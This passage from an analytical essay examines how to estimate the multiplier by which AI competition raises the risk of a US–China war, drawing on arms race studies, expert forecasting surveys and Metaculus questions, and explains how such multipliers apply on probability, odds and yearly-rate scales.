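Borrowing a ratio from past arms races makes sense only if AI competition is similar enough to an arms race. American politicians talk as if it is. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and that President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also argue that two of the main dangers, being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war, are familiar from past arms races. Kempkey and colleagues think arms race dynamics are already observable in military AI, and expect smaller wars to speed them up by showing which weapons work.

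But Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the race to superintelligence is closer to a one-sided buildup, which critics said Wallace's index wrongly counted as a race. Ioannis Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, argues that motivation distinguishes arms races from other mutual military buildups, and that research on the subject has stalled because motivation is so hard to measure. For example, two countries might both be investing heavily in AI because it is profitable.

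The older studies are also hard to apply to AI because they measured arms races by military spending, and private companies pay for much of the development of advanced AI. A company's new data centre would not appear in a defence budget, even if the armed forces later used models trained there, and much defence spending has nothing to do with AI.

The arms race analogy is fairly good for drones, targeting software and other military AI, which armed forces buy to keep up with each other. It is much weaker for the commercial race to AGI, where the danger comes mainly from a sudden shift in power. Research on expected power shifts fits that race better, but it doesn't supply a ratio that an analyst can use directly.

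### The ratios applied to one baseline

The 4% baseline over nine years comes from Siverson and Ward's counts of wars between pairs of major powers. It is reasonable here because it describes an average pair, and most pairs are not in an arms race at any given time. The table applies each ratio to the yearly rate.

| Source of the ratio | Multiplier | War within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace's raw count | 20 | 56% |
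| Sample's 1997 count | 3.2 | 12% |
| Newer data, strategic rivals only | 2.6 | 10% |
| Diehl's count | 1.9 | 7% |
| No effect, as among major states since 1945 | 1 | 4% |

Wallace's ratio gives a chance of war above 50%, while the ratio for strategic rivals, which partly controls for hostility, gives 10%. These estimates assume that an arms race doesn't change the number of disputes. If it provokes more of them, as Gibler and colleagues found, the estimates should be higher.

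The Cold War provides a check on the top row, where a multiplier of 20 implies a yearly rate of about 9%. At that rate, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had only a 2% chance of avoiding war from 1945 to 1989. A multiplier of 2.6 gives a 60% chance, so those 44 years of peace favour 2.6 over 20 by about 30 to 1. They also slightly favour a multiplier of 1, which gives an 82% chance, over 2.6. Nuclear deterrence, which may explain why the superpowers never fought, also applies to the United States and China.

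Wallace's ratio would raise the Metaculus forecast from 15% to 96%, and a multiplier of 2.6 would raise it to 34%. Neither result is usable, because the forecast already reflects the rivalry and both countries' growing arsenals.

Even 2.6 is probably too high for AI alone. It compares a full arms race with none, still includes some of the effect of hostility, and comes largely from wars before 1945. The United States and China are also competing in ships, missiles and nuclear weapons, so AI would account for only part of any arms race between them. An analyst who thinks AI competition is equally likely to have the full effect of an arms race or none would average the 10% and the 4% to get 7%, a multiplier of about 1.8. Arms race research gives little support for a much higher multiplier, and none of the studies isolates a ratio for AI.

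## Multipliers from conditional forecasts and expert elicitation

Past wars provide no risk ratio for AI, but an analyst can ask people to estimate one. The analyst asks for two conditional forecasts, the chance of war if some factor is present and the chance if it is absent, and divides the first by the second. Answers of 12% and 8%, for example, give a risk ratio of 1.5.

Asking how likely the factor is allows a check on the answers. If that probability is *p*, then

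overall chance of war = *p* × chance if present + (1 − *p*) × chance if absent

If the factor has a 25% chance of occurring, and a forecaster puts the chance of war at 12% with it and 8% without it, the implied overall chance is 9%. A forecaster who gives those two answers but an overall estimate of 15% has made a mistake, because the overall chance must lie between the two conditional ones.

### A panel on nuclear escalation

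Hu and colleagues applied the method in a study for the PAX sapiens foundation's Open Nuclear Network, working with the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The twenty participants received some training in forecasting before giving the overall estimate of 1.3% for a US–China nuclear exchange by 2030.

Next, the participants anonymously proposed factors that could lead to an exchange and voted on the most likely one. They chose the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, then chose eight events that could trigger it. Each participant estimated the chance of each event and of what might follow from it.

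Hu and colleagues pooled the answers with the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root. This suits a risk ratio because dividing one geometric mean by another gives the geometric mean of the participants' own ratios, as long as everyone answers both questions. But one very low answer can lower the result a lot. For example, if nineteen people say 3% and one says 0.0001%, the geometric mean is 1.8%.

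The pooled answers went into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events and each event's probability depends on the events whose arrows lead to it. Assuming that one event happens changes the probabilities of everything after it.

| Trigger, by 2030 | Chance | Chance of US nuclear deployment if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| China removes another claimant from a South China Sea outpost | 15% | 8.6% |
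| China–Philippines conflict, 100 or more deaths | 11% | 8.9% |
| Large military operation across the Taiwan Strait | 11% | 38% if China gains control, 15% if not |
| North–South Korea conflict, 100 or more deaths | 9.2% | 19% |
| China renounces its no-first-use pledge | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| The US or China resumes nuclear testing | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Japan fights North Korea or China, 100 or more deaths | 4% | 12% |
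| China–India conflict, 1,000 or more deaths | 3.9% | 6.2% |

The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with a deployment and 1.1% without one, a ratio of about 3. None of the eight triggers concerns AI, so this ratio does not directly measure an AI multiplier.

The three published probabilities also imply a chance of deployment of about 9%, since rearranging the formula above gives (1.3 − 1.1) / (3.4 − 1.1). The study's own figures look lower, at 3.8% if a given trigger doesn't happen and 3.9% to 6% overall, depending on the trigger. But each overall figure seems to allow for only one trigger at a time. Korea, for instance, adds 1.4 percentage points to the 3.8% (a 9.2% chance of a rise from 3.8% to 19%). Adding the contributions of all eight triggers gives just under 10%, close to the implied 9%. Because the published probabilities are rounded, the implied chance could be anywhere from 4% to 13%.

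For comparison, the 26 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. deploy nuclear missiles to Japan or the Philippines* (2024) gave an 8.7% chance of this happening before 2035. That is almost the same probability, but it covers about twice as long a period and only two countries.

In the network, the triggers affect the chance of a nuclear exchange only by making a US nuclear deployment more likely. The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with deployment and 1.1% without it. If China takes Taiwan, the chance of deployment is 38%, and the weighted average is the published 2.0%. The model therefore implies that a war over Taiwan adds no nuclear risk unless the United States deploys nuclear weapons, which is hard to believe. An AI trigger would have the same problem. If it doubled the chance of deployment from 3.8% to 7.6%, the chance of an exchange would rise only from 1.19% to 1.27%, a multiplier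 of 1.07. That multiplier would reflect the network's structure far more than the panel's beliefs about AI.

### Why the ratio is not a causal effect

Deployments, like arms races, tend to happen when relations are already dangerous, so an exchange could be three times as likely with a deployment as without one, even if deployments had no effect on the risk.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe crisis by 2030. The chance that the United States deploys nuclear weapons is 60% in a crisis and 3% otherwise. The chance of an exchange is 4.5% in a crisis and 0.94% otherwise, whether or not the United States deploys the weapons. Most deployments would then happen during crises, so the chance of an exchange is 3.4% with a deployment and 1.1% without one. The overall chance is 1.3%, and all three results match the panel's figures. Yet in this example, a promise never to deploy the weapons would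 not reduce the chance of an exchange.

Deployments could even make an exchange less likely. Hu and colleagues describe a long-running, unresolved dispute over whether forward-deployed weapons deter an attack or provoke one. If they deter an attack, the causal multiplier is below 1 even though the conditional ratio is 3. Hu and colleagues nonetheless call deployment the "single most consequential risk amplifier" in their executive summary, which is a causal claim that the ratio cannot establish.

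Forecasts about AI would have the same problem. Suppose the condition is that the US government takes over the country's leading AI companies to beat China. A takeover would be more likely if relations had already become much worse, so forecasters who raised their estimates of war would be responding partly to the worse relations.

A forecaster who learns only that the takeover has happened should multiply the estimate by the full conditional ratio. But an analyst adjusting a baseline for AI usually needs the causal effect, because the baseline already reflects the state of US–China relations and the multiplier should capture only what AI adds.

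### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus lets users post a conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate the chance of an event both if a condition is met and if it isn't. Once the condition resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the branch that didn't happen.

will_aldred, in *US SLCM 2030 → US-China war before 2035?*, used a condition about an American sea-launched cruise missile. Six forecasters gave a 10% chance of war if the condition was met and 4% if it wasn't, a ratio of 2.5. It is hard to see how one type of missile could more than double the risk of war. The forecasters may have taken it as a sign of a worsening rivalry, or one or two of them may simply have moved the figures a long way. The condition has resolved as met, so nobody will find out whether 4% was a good forecast.

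The Taiwan pair mentioned earlier, will_aldred's *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan? → US-China war before 2035?* (2024), had 22 forecasters and almost equal forecasts, 5% and 4.9%. A separate Metaculus forecast put the chance of such a threat before 2030 at only 3%, so the site will almost certainly annul the "if yes" branch, and a careless answer there is unlikely to affect a forecaster's score. The near-equal forecasts are therefore weak evidence that an American nuclear threat over Taiwan would make almost no difference to the chance of war.

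Pairs of forecasts that make a US–China war conditional on AI are hard to find. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), a related question on Metaculus, had a forecast of 30% from 34 people in late 2025. It gives no multiplier, because it has no matching forecast without AGI and deterrence could fail without a war. Metaculus' forecast of a third world war within five years of AGI was 8% at the time. Even if every such war followed a failure of deterrence, the two forecasts imply that at least 73% of failures would not lead to one.

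An analyst could still build a rough multiplier from the 30%. Clare puts the yearly rate of great power war at 2% before 1945 and 0.4% under durable peace. If nuclear deterrence explains the whole difference, losing it would multiply the rate by 5, and a 30% chance of losing it would give an average multiplier of 2.2 for the years after AGI. That is probably too high, since deterrence is unlikely to be the only reason for the long peace. The 30% also comes from only a few people.

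### Asking for causal effects

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network that also included some questions about causes. The respondents were 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The main question was the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

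Hu and colleagues cite a 1% baseline from this survey to support their own 1.3%. If they mean the superforecasters' headline figure, the match is a coincidence, because that figure covers a catastrophe anywhere in the world by 2045, while the 1.3% covers any US–China exchange by 2030.

The first part of the survey asked how events before 2030 would change the forecast. These were ordinary conditional questions, and a footnote warns readers not to treat the answers as causal effects. The second part asked about policies, and Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would itself cause. For an arms control treaty, for example, participants were supposed to count the effect it might have by reducing the number of weapons, but not the fact that it might be a sign of improved relations.

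Under one of the policies, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 0.8, and the median superforecaster said 0.93. These estimates imply that the risk without the policy is 1.25 times (experts) or 1.08 times (superforecasters) the risk with it. For the middle half of the experts, this ratio ranges from about 1.04 to 1.7.

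These are unusually direct estimates of how much one use of AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, and they are modest. They are a poor substitute for a US–China multiplier because the outcome is a worldwide catastrophe, the policy addresses only one use of AI and might not remove all of its danger, and some of the benefit might come from the trust such an agreement would build.

The survey also offers a rare test of how multipliers combine. Multiplying the experts' median answers for six policies, including the one on AI, gives 0.35. When Williams and colleagues asked the experts about all six together, the median answer was 0.5. The product of the medians need not equal the median combined answer, but the gap suggests that experts expected some overlap between the policies' effects. The superforecasters' combined answer was slightly lower than their product (0.58 versus 0.64). An analyst who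 has separate AI multipliers for several pathways should therefore also ask about their combined effect.

The answers about events need a different correction. The median expert would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 if China invaded Taiwan and by 1.8 if fighting between the United States and China killed 500 people. These figures are relative to the overall forecast, so they understate the risk ratio. If the event has probability *p* and multiplies the overall forecast by *r*, then

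risk ratio = *r* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *r*)

The median expert gave an invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance, so the ratio of 2.3 becomes a risk ratio of about 4. (This treats the two medians as one person's answers, so it is only approximate.)

The correction matters even more for AI, because most forecasters already expect intense competition. Suppose a forecaster thinks such competition is 90% likely, and learning that it was certain would raise their estimate of war by only 5% in relative terms. The risk ratio between war with and without intense competition is then 1.9. A forecaster may therefore barely change their estimate after news about the AI race, yet still believe that the race nearly doubles the risk of war.

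People also make mistakes with these questions. Although the median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, 50 of the 151 gave at least one answer that was logically inconsistent or contradicted their written reasons. Williams and colleagues dropped those answers, which were fewer than 5% of the total. An online form could catch the logical errors while participants can still correct them.

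### Disagreement about levels and ratios

In workshops that the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024, 36 experts estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each stage to the next. For one US–China scenario, their implied probabilities of all-out nuclear war differed by up to twenty orders of magnitude, partly because the estimates for each stage are multiplied together. For example, lowering the chance of each of five steps from 10% to 1% reduces the overall probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion.

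Experts may disagree less about ratios than about levels of risk. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the top of the experts' middle range was about 18 times the bottom for the risk of catastrophe, but 1.6 times for the effect of the AI policy. The Carnegie participants disagreed wildly about the level of risk, but the three workshops produced similar rankings of which steps it would be most useful to prevent (partly because of how Carnegie defined usefulness). A panel that can't agree on the chance of a US–China war might therefore still roughly agree on how much AI multiplies it.

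But this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. A 20% cut is the sort of moderate, round answer people give when they have little idea, and estimates can't differ much when nobody expects the policy to do harm. Multipliers for AI could be above or below 1, so estimates of them would probably vary more.

### A model from climate research

Researchers on climate and war faced a similar problem after a decade of contradictory studies. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, addressed it by interviewing experts who disagreed. From about 65 candidates, they chose twelve with different disciplines and past conclusions. Eleven accepted, including James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war came up earlier.

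Each expert read a briefing book of relevant studies and then sat for an interview of six to eight hours. The interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, to keep the experts from anchoring on a first number, and made them respond to colleagues who disagreed. *A new approach to assessing the climate-conflict relationship*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), gives one of the prompts: "Imagine you are wrong. Could you explain how that could be the case?" The group then met for two days. Afterward, each expert could revise their estimates, and the group wrote up the results together.

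Climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, according to the experts' best estimates. Each expert also gave a range, and all the ranges included 10%. If climate had caused all the risk it influenced, the implied multipliers would be 1.03 to 1.25. These are probably upper estimates, because climate can influence a conflict without causing it, and some of its influence reduces risk.

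For the future, Mach and colleagues asked how likely climate change was to increase conflict risk substantially.

| Situation | Average estimate | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts to date | 5% | 0–15% |
| About 2°C of warming | 13% | not given here |
| About 4°C of warming | 26% | 10–50% |

The 26% can't serve as a multiplier because it is the probability of a substantial increase and doesn't measure how large the increase would be. An AI panel should ask for the size directly.

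The two warming scenarios assume that societies stay as they are now, with the same wealth and government capacity. This separates the effect of warming from everything else that will change by the time it happens. Even so, the experts were less certain about 4°C, because it could affect conflict in ways that have no precedent. Most of the effects of advanced AI also have no precedent, and an AI panel would have much less data than the climate experts, who could consult studies of past droughts and wars. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a later review, reports that newer and more detailed studies have tended to support a link between climate and conflict that older ones often failed to find.

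In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme objects that the study doesn't make clear whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. A drought that would have happened without climate change is an effect of climate only. "AI" is at least as ambiguous, since it could mean the systems that armed forces already use, future progress in AI, or the political contest over who leads.

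### Questions for an AI panel

The condition in an AI question also has to be observable. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters on Metaculus whether the United States and China would build neural networks into their nuclear command systems by 2028. The answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but the question counted only cases that became public by 2038. One forecaster thought China was 70% likely to do it but that the public had only a 15% chance of finding out, which gives about a 10% chance of a case that would count.

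Secrecy of this kind would push a risk ratio towards 1. Suppose that forecaster is right and the networks triple the chance of war, from 2% to 6%. Most cases in which China uses them would then count as "no", which would raise the average risk in that branch to 4.7% and make the measured ratio 1.3 instead of the true 3.

An AI panel could define war as fighting between the United States and China that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months and begins before 2036. Each participant would answer these questions in private:

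1. What is the chance of such a war?
2. What is the chance that either government publicly takes control of its country's leading AI developer before 2031? What is the chance of war after that date if it does, and if it doesn't?
3. Suppose a technical obstacle stops AI progress in both countries at the level of December 2026, and nothing else about their relations changes. What is the chance of war?
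4. Suppose instead that AI had never advanced beyond its level in 2020. What would the chance of war be now?
5. By which routes does AI change the risk, and does it raise or lower the risk through each?
6. How low and how high could the multiplier plausibly be?
7. Imagine that your multiplier is badly wrong. What is the most likely reason?
8. What will the median participant answer to questions 1 and 3?

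Dividing the first answer by the third gives the multiplier for future progress in AI, and dividing it by the fourth gives the multiplier for everything since 2020. A participant who answers 10%, 8% and 7% to those three questions gives multipliers of 1.25 and about 1.4. Both parts of each ratio come from the same person, so the answers also show how much AI risk that person's forecast already includes, which is the number missing from the correction for double counting.

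Question 2 is included for comparison. The same participant might say that a takeover would make war 2.5 times as likely, mainly because governments take over companies when they already expect trouble. Question 3 avoids this problem by attributing the stop in AI progress to a technical obstacle rather than to an agreement, which would reveal a great deal about relations between the two countries.

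The participants should disagree about AI from the start, as the climate experts did about climate, and some of them should be Chinese. Williams and colleagues had very few participants from East Asia and regretted it. After answering privately, the participants would discuss their reasons and revise their answers, and the organisers would publish every answer along with the median.

Nobody will ever be able to score the answers to questions 3 and 4, because those questions describe worlds that almost certainly won't exist. Question 8 is a partial remedy that Williams and colleagues also used. There is limited evidence that people who predict a group's answers well also forecast real events well, and it may not apply to forecasts ten years ahead.

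## Applying the multiplier: probabilities, odds and yearly rates

"AI doubles the risk of war" can mean that it doubles the probability, the odds or the yearly rate, and each gives a different answer. Most of the examples below start from a 15% chance of a US–China war over the nine years to January 2035, the forecast from a question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL. For illustration, they treat this forecast as excluding the effect of AI, though it probably already includes some.

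### Three scales

In the table, *p* is the baseline probability and *m* is the multiplier.

| Scale | Formula | *m* = 2 | *m* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | *m* × *p* | 30% | 105% |
| Yearly rate | 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* | 27.8% | 67.9% |
| Odds | *mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*) | 26.1% | 55.3% |

The odds formula converts the probability to odds, applies the multiplier, and converts the result back to a probability. A 15% chance is odds of 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. Doubling the odds gives 0.353, which converts back to a probability of 0.353 / 1.353, or 26.1%.

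The formula for the yearly rate starts from the 85% chance of peace. Doubling the yearly rate has the same effect as living through the nine years twice, so the chance of peace falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Metzger and Jones give the general derivation in *Appendices for “Getting Time Right”*. If *H* is the rate added up over the period, the chance that no war has started by the end is e^(−*H*). Multiplying the rate by *m* changes this to e^(−*mH*), which is the original chance of peace raised to the power *m*.

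That derivation holds even if the rate changes over time. For example, if most of the risk came after Taiwan's 2028 election, doubling the rate throughout would still give 27.8%.

For small risks, the choice of scale hardly matters. Doubling a 3% baseline gives 6.0% using probabilities, 5.9% using yearly rates and 5.8% using odds. The results differ more as the baseline or multiplier grows, and multiplying a 15% probability by 7 gives an impossible 105%. *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios* (Cummings, 2009) explains that a risk ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the baseline, which is about 6.7 for a 15% baseline. Multipliers applied to odds or yearly rates have no such limit.

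Multiplying the probability directly goes wrong well before the result reaches 100%, so capping it there doesn't fix the problem. A multiplier of 6 turns a 15% baseline into 90%, which is below the cap, but applying the same multiplier to the yearly rate gives 62%, and applying it to the odds gives 51%.

### Choosing the scale

A multiplier should be applied on the scale on which it was estimated. A ratio of two nine-year probabilities, such as a forecaster's answers with and without AI, applies to the nine-year probability. It should be converted before it is used with a very different baseline or a much longer period. Because the probability of war counts only the first outbreak, doubling the yearly rate behind the 15% forecast multiplies that probability by 1.98 over one year, 1.85 over nine and 1.64 over twenty-five.

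Multiplying the yearly rate suits a factor that acts for as long as it is present, as AI competition would. The proportional hazards model, a standard statistical model of how long something lasts, also multiplies a rate. The multiplier stays the same over time, but the underlying rate can vary in any way. *The Hazard of War* applies a version of this model, Cox regression, to wars between states, controlling for shared borders, alliances and whether the countries are major powers.

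Much of the research on the causes of war uses logistic regression, which estimates effects on the odds of war. It is easy to apply the resulting odds ratios to the wrong period. The data usually have one row per pair of countries per year, so an odds ratio applies to the odds of war in a single year. *Back to the Future* describes logistic regression with added terms for time as the standard method for such data.

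An analyst who finds an odds ratio of 7 in one of these studies should therefore apply it to the yearly odds, not the nine-year odds. The 15% baseline is about 1.8% a year. Multiplying the yearly odds by 7 raises that to 11.3%, which makes the chance of war over nine years 66%, close to the 68% from multiplying the yearly rate by 7. Multiplying the nine-year odds by 7 gives only 55%. Beck, Katz and Tucker (1997), in *Beyond Ordinary Logit*, explain why the first two results are so close. Yearly conflict data are data on how long peace lasts, grouped into years, and the logistic model is almost identical to the grouped form of the proportional hazards model when the chance of an event in a year is below 25%. For a rare event such as war, a published yearly odds ratio can therefore be used as a multiplier on the yearly rate.

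Controlling for how long each pair of states has been at peace matters more than the choice between those two models. Oneal and Russett found that both trade and democracy made disputes less likely, using 827 pairs of states between 1951 and 1985. When Beck and colleagues controlled for time at peace, the effect of trade shrank to about a fifth of its size and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of democracy hardly changed. A ratio from a study without this control may be partly an artefact of the omission.

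Multiplying the nine-year odds makes sense when AI competition is treated as evidence. If news is twice as likely in futures that lead to war by 2035 as in futures that don't, Bayes' rule doubles the odds of war, which raises its probability from 15% to 26.1%.

The same increase in risk can be expressed as three different multipliers. A rise from 15% to 27.8% multiplies the probability by 1.85, the yearly rate by 2 and the odds by 2.2. If the baseline is known, each multiplier can be converted exactly into the others. *Optimal approximate conversions of odds ratios and hazard ratios to risk ratios* (VanderWeele, 2020) derives approximations for cases in which the probabilities are known only to lie within a range.

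### Moving a multiplier to another baseline

None of the three scales guarantees that a multiplier estimated for one baseline will hold for another. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. Each player has a one-in-six chance of being shot, and some players and non-players die of other causes over the following month. Because the game changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have survived, it multiplies the risk of death enormously for healthy people but only slightly for the very ill. In both cases, playing multiplies the chance of survival by five-sixths.

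If AI works like the roulette, it turns a fixed share of otherwise peaceful futures into wars. If it raises the risk from 15% to 30%, that share is about 18%. With a 3% baseline, the same share raises the risk to 20%, a multiplier of 6.7 instead of 2. When AI creates a separate route to war in this way, adding the risk from that route to the baseline is safer than multiplying the baseline.

However, a factor that only reduces a risk, by preventing a fixed share of cases, has the same risk ratio at any baseline. In an example from Colnet and colleagues, blood pressure treatment cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its previous level both in patients with a 1.5% risk and in patients with a 20% risk. Similarly, if better monitoring by AI prevented a fifth of the wars that would otherwise happen, multiplying the probability by 0.8 would be correct for a baseline of 3% or 15%.

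It is reasonable to multiply probabilities when AI prevents wars and yearly rates when it aggravates existing disputes. An analyst who thinks AI does both should probably use the yearly rate for both effects. Multiplying the yearly rate implied by a 15% probability of war by 0.8 gives a probability of 12.2%, compared with 12% from multiplying the probability directly. That difference is too small to justify a second method.

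### Multipliers need dates

A multiplier should come with the years in which it applies. If AI doubles the yearly rate in only four of the nine years, and the baseline risk is spread evenly, the chance of war is 20.9%, not 27.8%. The four doubled years count as eight and the other five count as five, so the period carries as much risk as thirteen ordinary years:

1 − 0.85^(13/9) = 20.9%

In effect, the multiplier for the whole period is 13/9, or 1.44.

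If the risk isn't spread evenly, what matters is how much of it falls in the affected years. With *s* as the share of the total rate that falls in those years, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1 + (*m* − 1)*s*)

For four average years, *s* is 4/9. If those years held 70% of the baseline risk, perhaps because American officials are right that an invasion of Taiwan is unlikely before 2028, the chance of war would be 24%. If they held only 20% of it, the chance would be 18%.

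Without dates, "AI doubles the yearly risk" could mean a doubling throughout the period, which gives 27.8%, or a doubling during a single year of very fast progress, which gives 16.5%. Readers also need the dates to apply the multiplier to a forecast that covers a different period. A multiplier that runs from 2031 to 2050 has no effect on a forecast that ends in 2030, but it affects most of the years in a forecast that ends in 2050.

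Proportional hazards models have the same problem, because they assume that a factor's effect stays constant over time. Metzger and Jones describe a common correction, which is to let the effect vary. An analyst can do this by hand, using a different multiplier for each period.

The start date is often uncertain. If the doubling is equally likely to begin in January 2031 or not to begin before 2035, the chance of war is the average of 20.9% and 15%, or about 18%.

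### Uncertain multipliers

Averaging is less straightforward when the size of the multiplier is uncertain. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, for example, starts from the possibility that a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall in risk are equally likely. The mean of these two multipliers, 10 and 0.1, is 5.05, even though they cancel out on a scale of ratios. Their midpoint on that scale is 1, which would naturally be reported as AI having no effect on balance.

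Using the round numbers of a 1% yearly rate over ten years, the baseline is 9.5%.

| Method | Yearly rate | War within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 1% | 9.5% |
| Multiplier of 10 | 10% | 63% |
| Multiplier of 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of the two outcomes | – | 32% |
| Mean multiplier of 5.05 | 5.05% | 40% |

The neutral-sounding multiplier more than triples the chance of war, because a tenfold rise adds far more risk than a tenfold fall removes. This is a good reason not to pool experts' multipliers with a geometric mean when the goal is a final probability. If half of a panel chose 10 and the other half chose 0.1, the geometric mean would be 1, a value that no member believes.

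The correct answer here is 32%, because the multiplier has one unknown value for the whole decade. Using the mean rate gives 40% because it spreads the risk evenly over both cases. The risk is actually concentrated in the futures where the multiplier is 10. Many of those futures have a war early on, and the remaining high-risk years can't add another first war. If the multiplier were drawn afresh every year, the chance of war would be about 39%, and the mean rate would be a good approximation.

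The error grows with the length of the forecast. Over one year, averaging the outcomes gives 4.8% and using the mean rate gives 4.9%. In one example from *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treating an uncertain yearly risk as fixed gives a 76% chance of nuclear war within 100 years, while a model that allows for the uncertainty gives 57%. The second figure is lower because the estimated rate falls with each peaceful year, as in Clare's model.

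The same applies to an AI multiplier. Ten years of peace would be much less surprising if the multiplier were 0.1 than if it were 10, and would cut the probability of the tenfold rise from 50% to 27%. The update is this large only because the two multipliers are so far apart. With more ordinary multipliers of 2 and 0.5, and the 15% baseline, averaging the two probabilities of war gives 17.8%, while using the average rate gives 18.4%. Either method works for a range that narrow, but an analyst with a wide range should calculate the probability of war for each possible multiplier and average the results, weighting each by how likely its multiplier is.

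### Combining several factors

War estimates often have more than one multiplier. Suppose an analyst uses multipliers of 1.5 for AI competition, 2 for a crisis over Taiwan and 1.5 for a shift in the balance of power, and that all three apply for the full nine years. Their product is 4.5, which raises the 15% baseline to 52%.

Multiplying the effects of several factors together is valid if each factor multiplies the yearly rate by the same amount whether or not the others are present. The factors can occur together, as long as the analyst estimated each multiplier with the others held fixed.

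That condition is hard to meet here. If AI makes war more likely only by shifting the balance of power, multiplying by 1.5 for AI and again by 1.5 for the power shift counts the same effect twice. The combined multiplier should then be 3, which gives a 39% chance of war. If the power shift in turn matters only because it sets off a crisis over Taiwan, only the crisis multiplier of 2 applies, and the chance is 27.8%. Treating these three stages of one process as separate factors would nearly double that estimate.

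A shared cause produces a similar error even when none of the factors leads to another. In a simple example, the relationship is calm half the time and hostile half the time, and war is three times as likely per year when it is hostile. Intense AI competition, a Taiwan crisis and a rapid arms build-up each occur in 80% of hostile years and 20% of calm ones, but have no effect of their own on the risk of war. Comparing years with and without one of these factors would suggest that it multiplies the yearly rate of war by about 1.9. Multiplying the three apparent effects together gives 6.4. Yet a year with all three is only 2.9 times as dangerous as a year with none, because hostility can't do more than triple the risk. If the chance of war is 15% with none of the factors present, applying the 6.4 multiplier to the yearly rate gives 65% with all three, while the correct figure is 37%.

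*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) tested seven conditions thought to make a pair of states more likely to fight, including being neighbours, being major powers, having similar strength and being highly militarised. Taken one at a time, the conditions were generally associated with war between 1816 and 1965, but some of the results changed when Bremer analysed all seven together. Multiplying separately estimated ratios could therefore give a misleading figure for the United States and China, which meet several of the conditions. If all seven applied and each ratio were only 1.5, the product would be about 17.

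Public health researchers see the same overlap in causes of death. In an example from Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths*, smoking and another risk factor each account for 60% of the deaths in a group, but removing both would prevent 80% of them, not 120%. Some of the deaths happened only because both factors were present, so they count towards both shares. A 60% share converts to a multiplier of 2.5 and an 80% share to a multiplier of 5, so multiplying the two factors' multipliers would give 6.25 instead of 5.

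One remedy that Our World in Data describes is to take the factors in order and ask what each adds once the earlier ones are accounted for. For a war estimate, the analyst might first set a multiplier for the shift in power from all causes, then estimate how much AI further raises the risk of war between two countries whose relative power is changing at that speed. The second multiplier will often be smaller than a stand-alone AI multiplier. It could be larger if short decision times matter little in calm years but a great deal during a blockade of Taiwan.

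### Baseline or multiplier

The table shows the chance of war over nine years for a range of baselines and multipliers, with each multiplier applied to the yearly rate throughout the period. The lowest baseline is close to the one from Clare's historical estimate. The 5% row matches the forecast on the conditional question by will_aldred, and 20% was the top of the range shown for the main Metaculus question in December 2024.

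| Baseline | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 3 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 14% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 10% | 15% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| 15% | 7.8% | 15% | 22% | 28% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 49% | 67% |

Across the whole table, the multiplier affects the result slightly more than the baseline does. The multiplier varies by a factor of 10, while the yearly rate implied by a 20% baseline is about 7 times the rate implied by a 3% baseline.

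But the table's outer columns (multipliers) are harder to defend than its outer rows (baselines). Published sources support baselines across almost the entire range, whereas research on arms races gives little support for an AI multiplier much above 2. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises a 10% baseline to 19% at most. With the multiplier fixed at 1.5, raising the baseline from 3% to 20% raises the result from 4.5% to 28%. An analyst who accepts those ranges should therefore spend most of their time on estimating the baseline.

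Someone who takes both the tenfold rise and the tenfold fall seriously should do the opposite, because that range spans a factor of 100, far more than any dispute over baselines. In most of the table, the choice of scale matters less than either input. But the 67% in the bottom right corner would be 56% if the multiplier applied to the nine-year odds and 100% if it applied to the probability.

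## Routes to war that a multiplier leaves out

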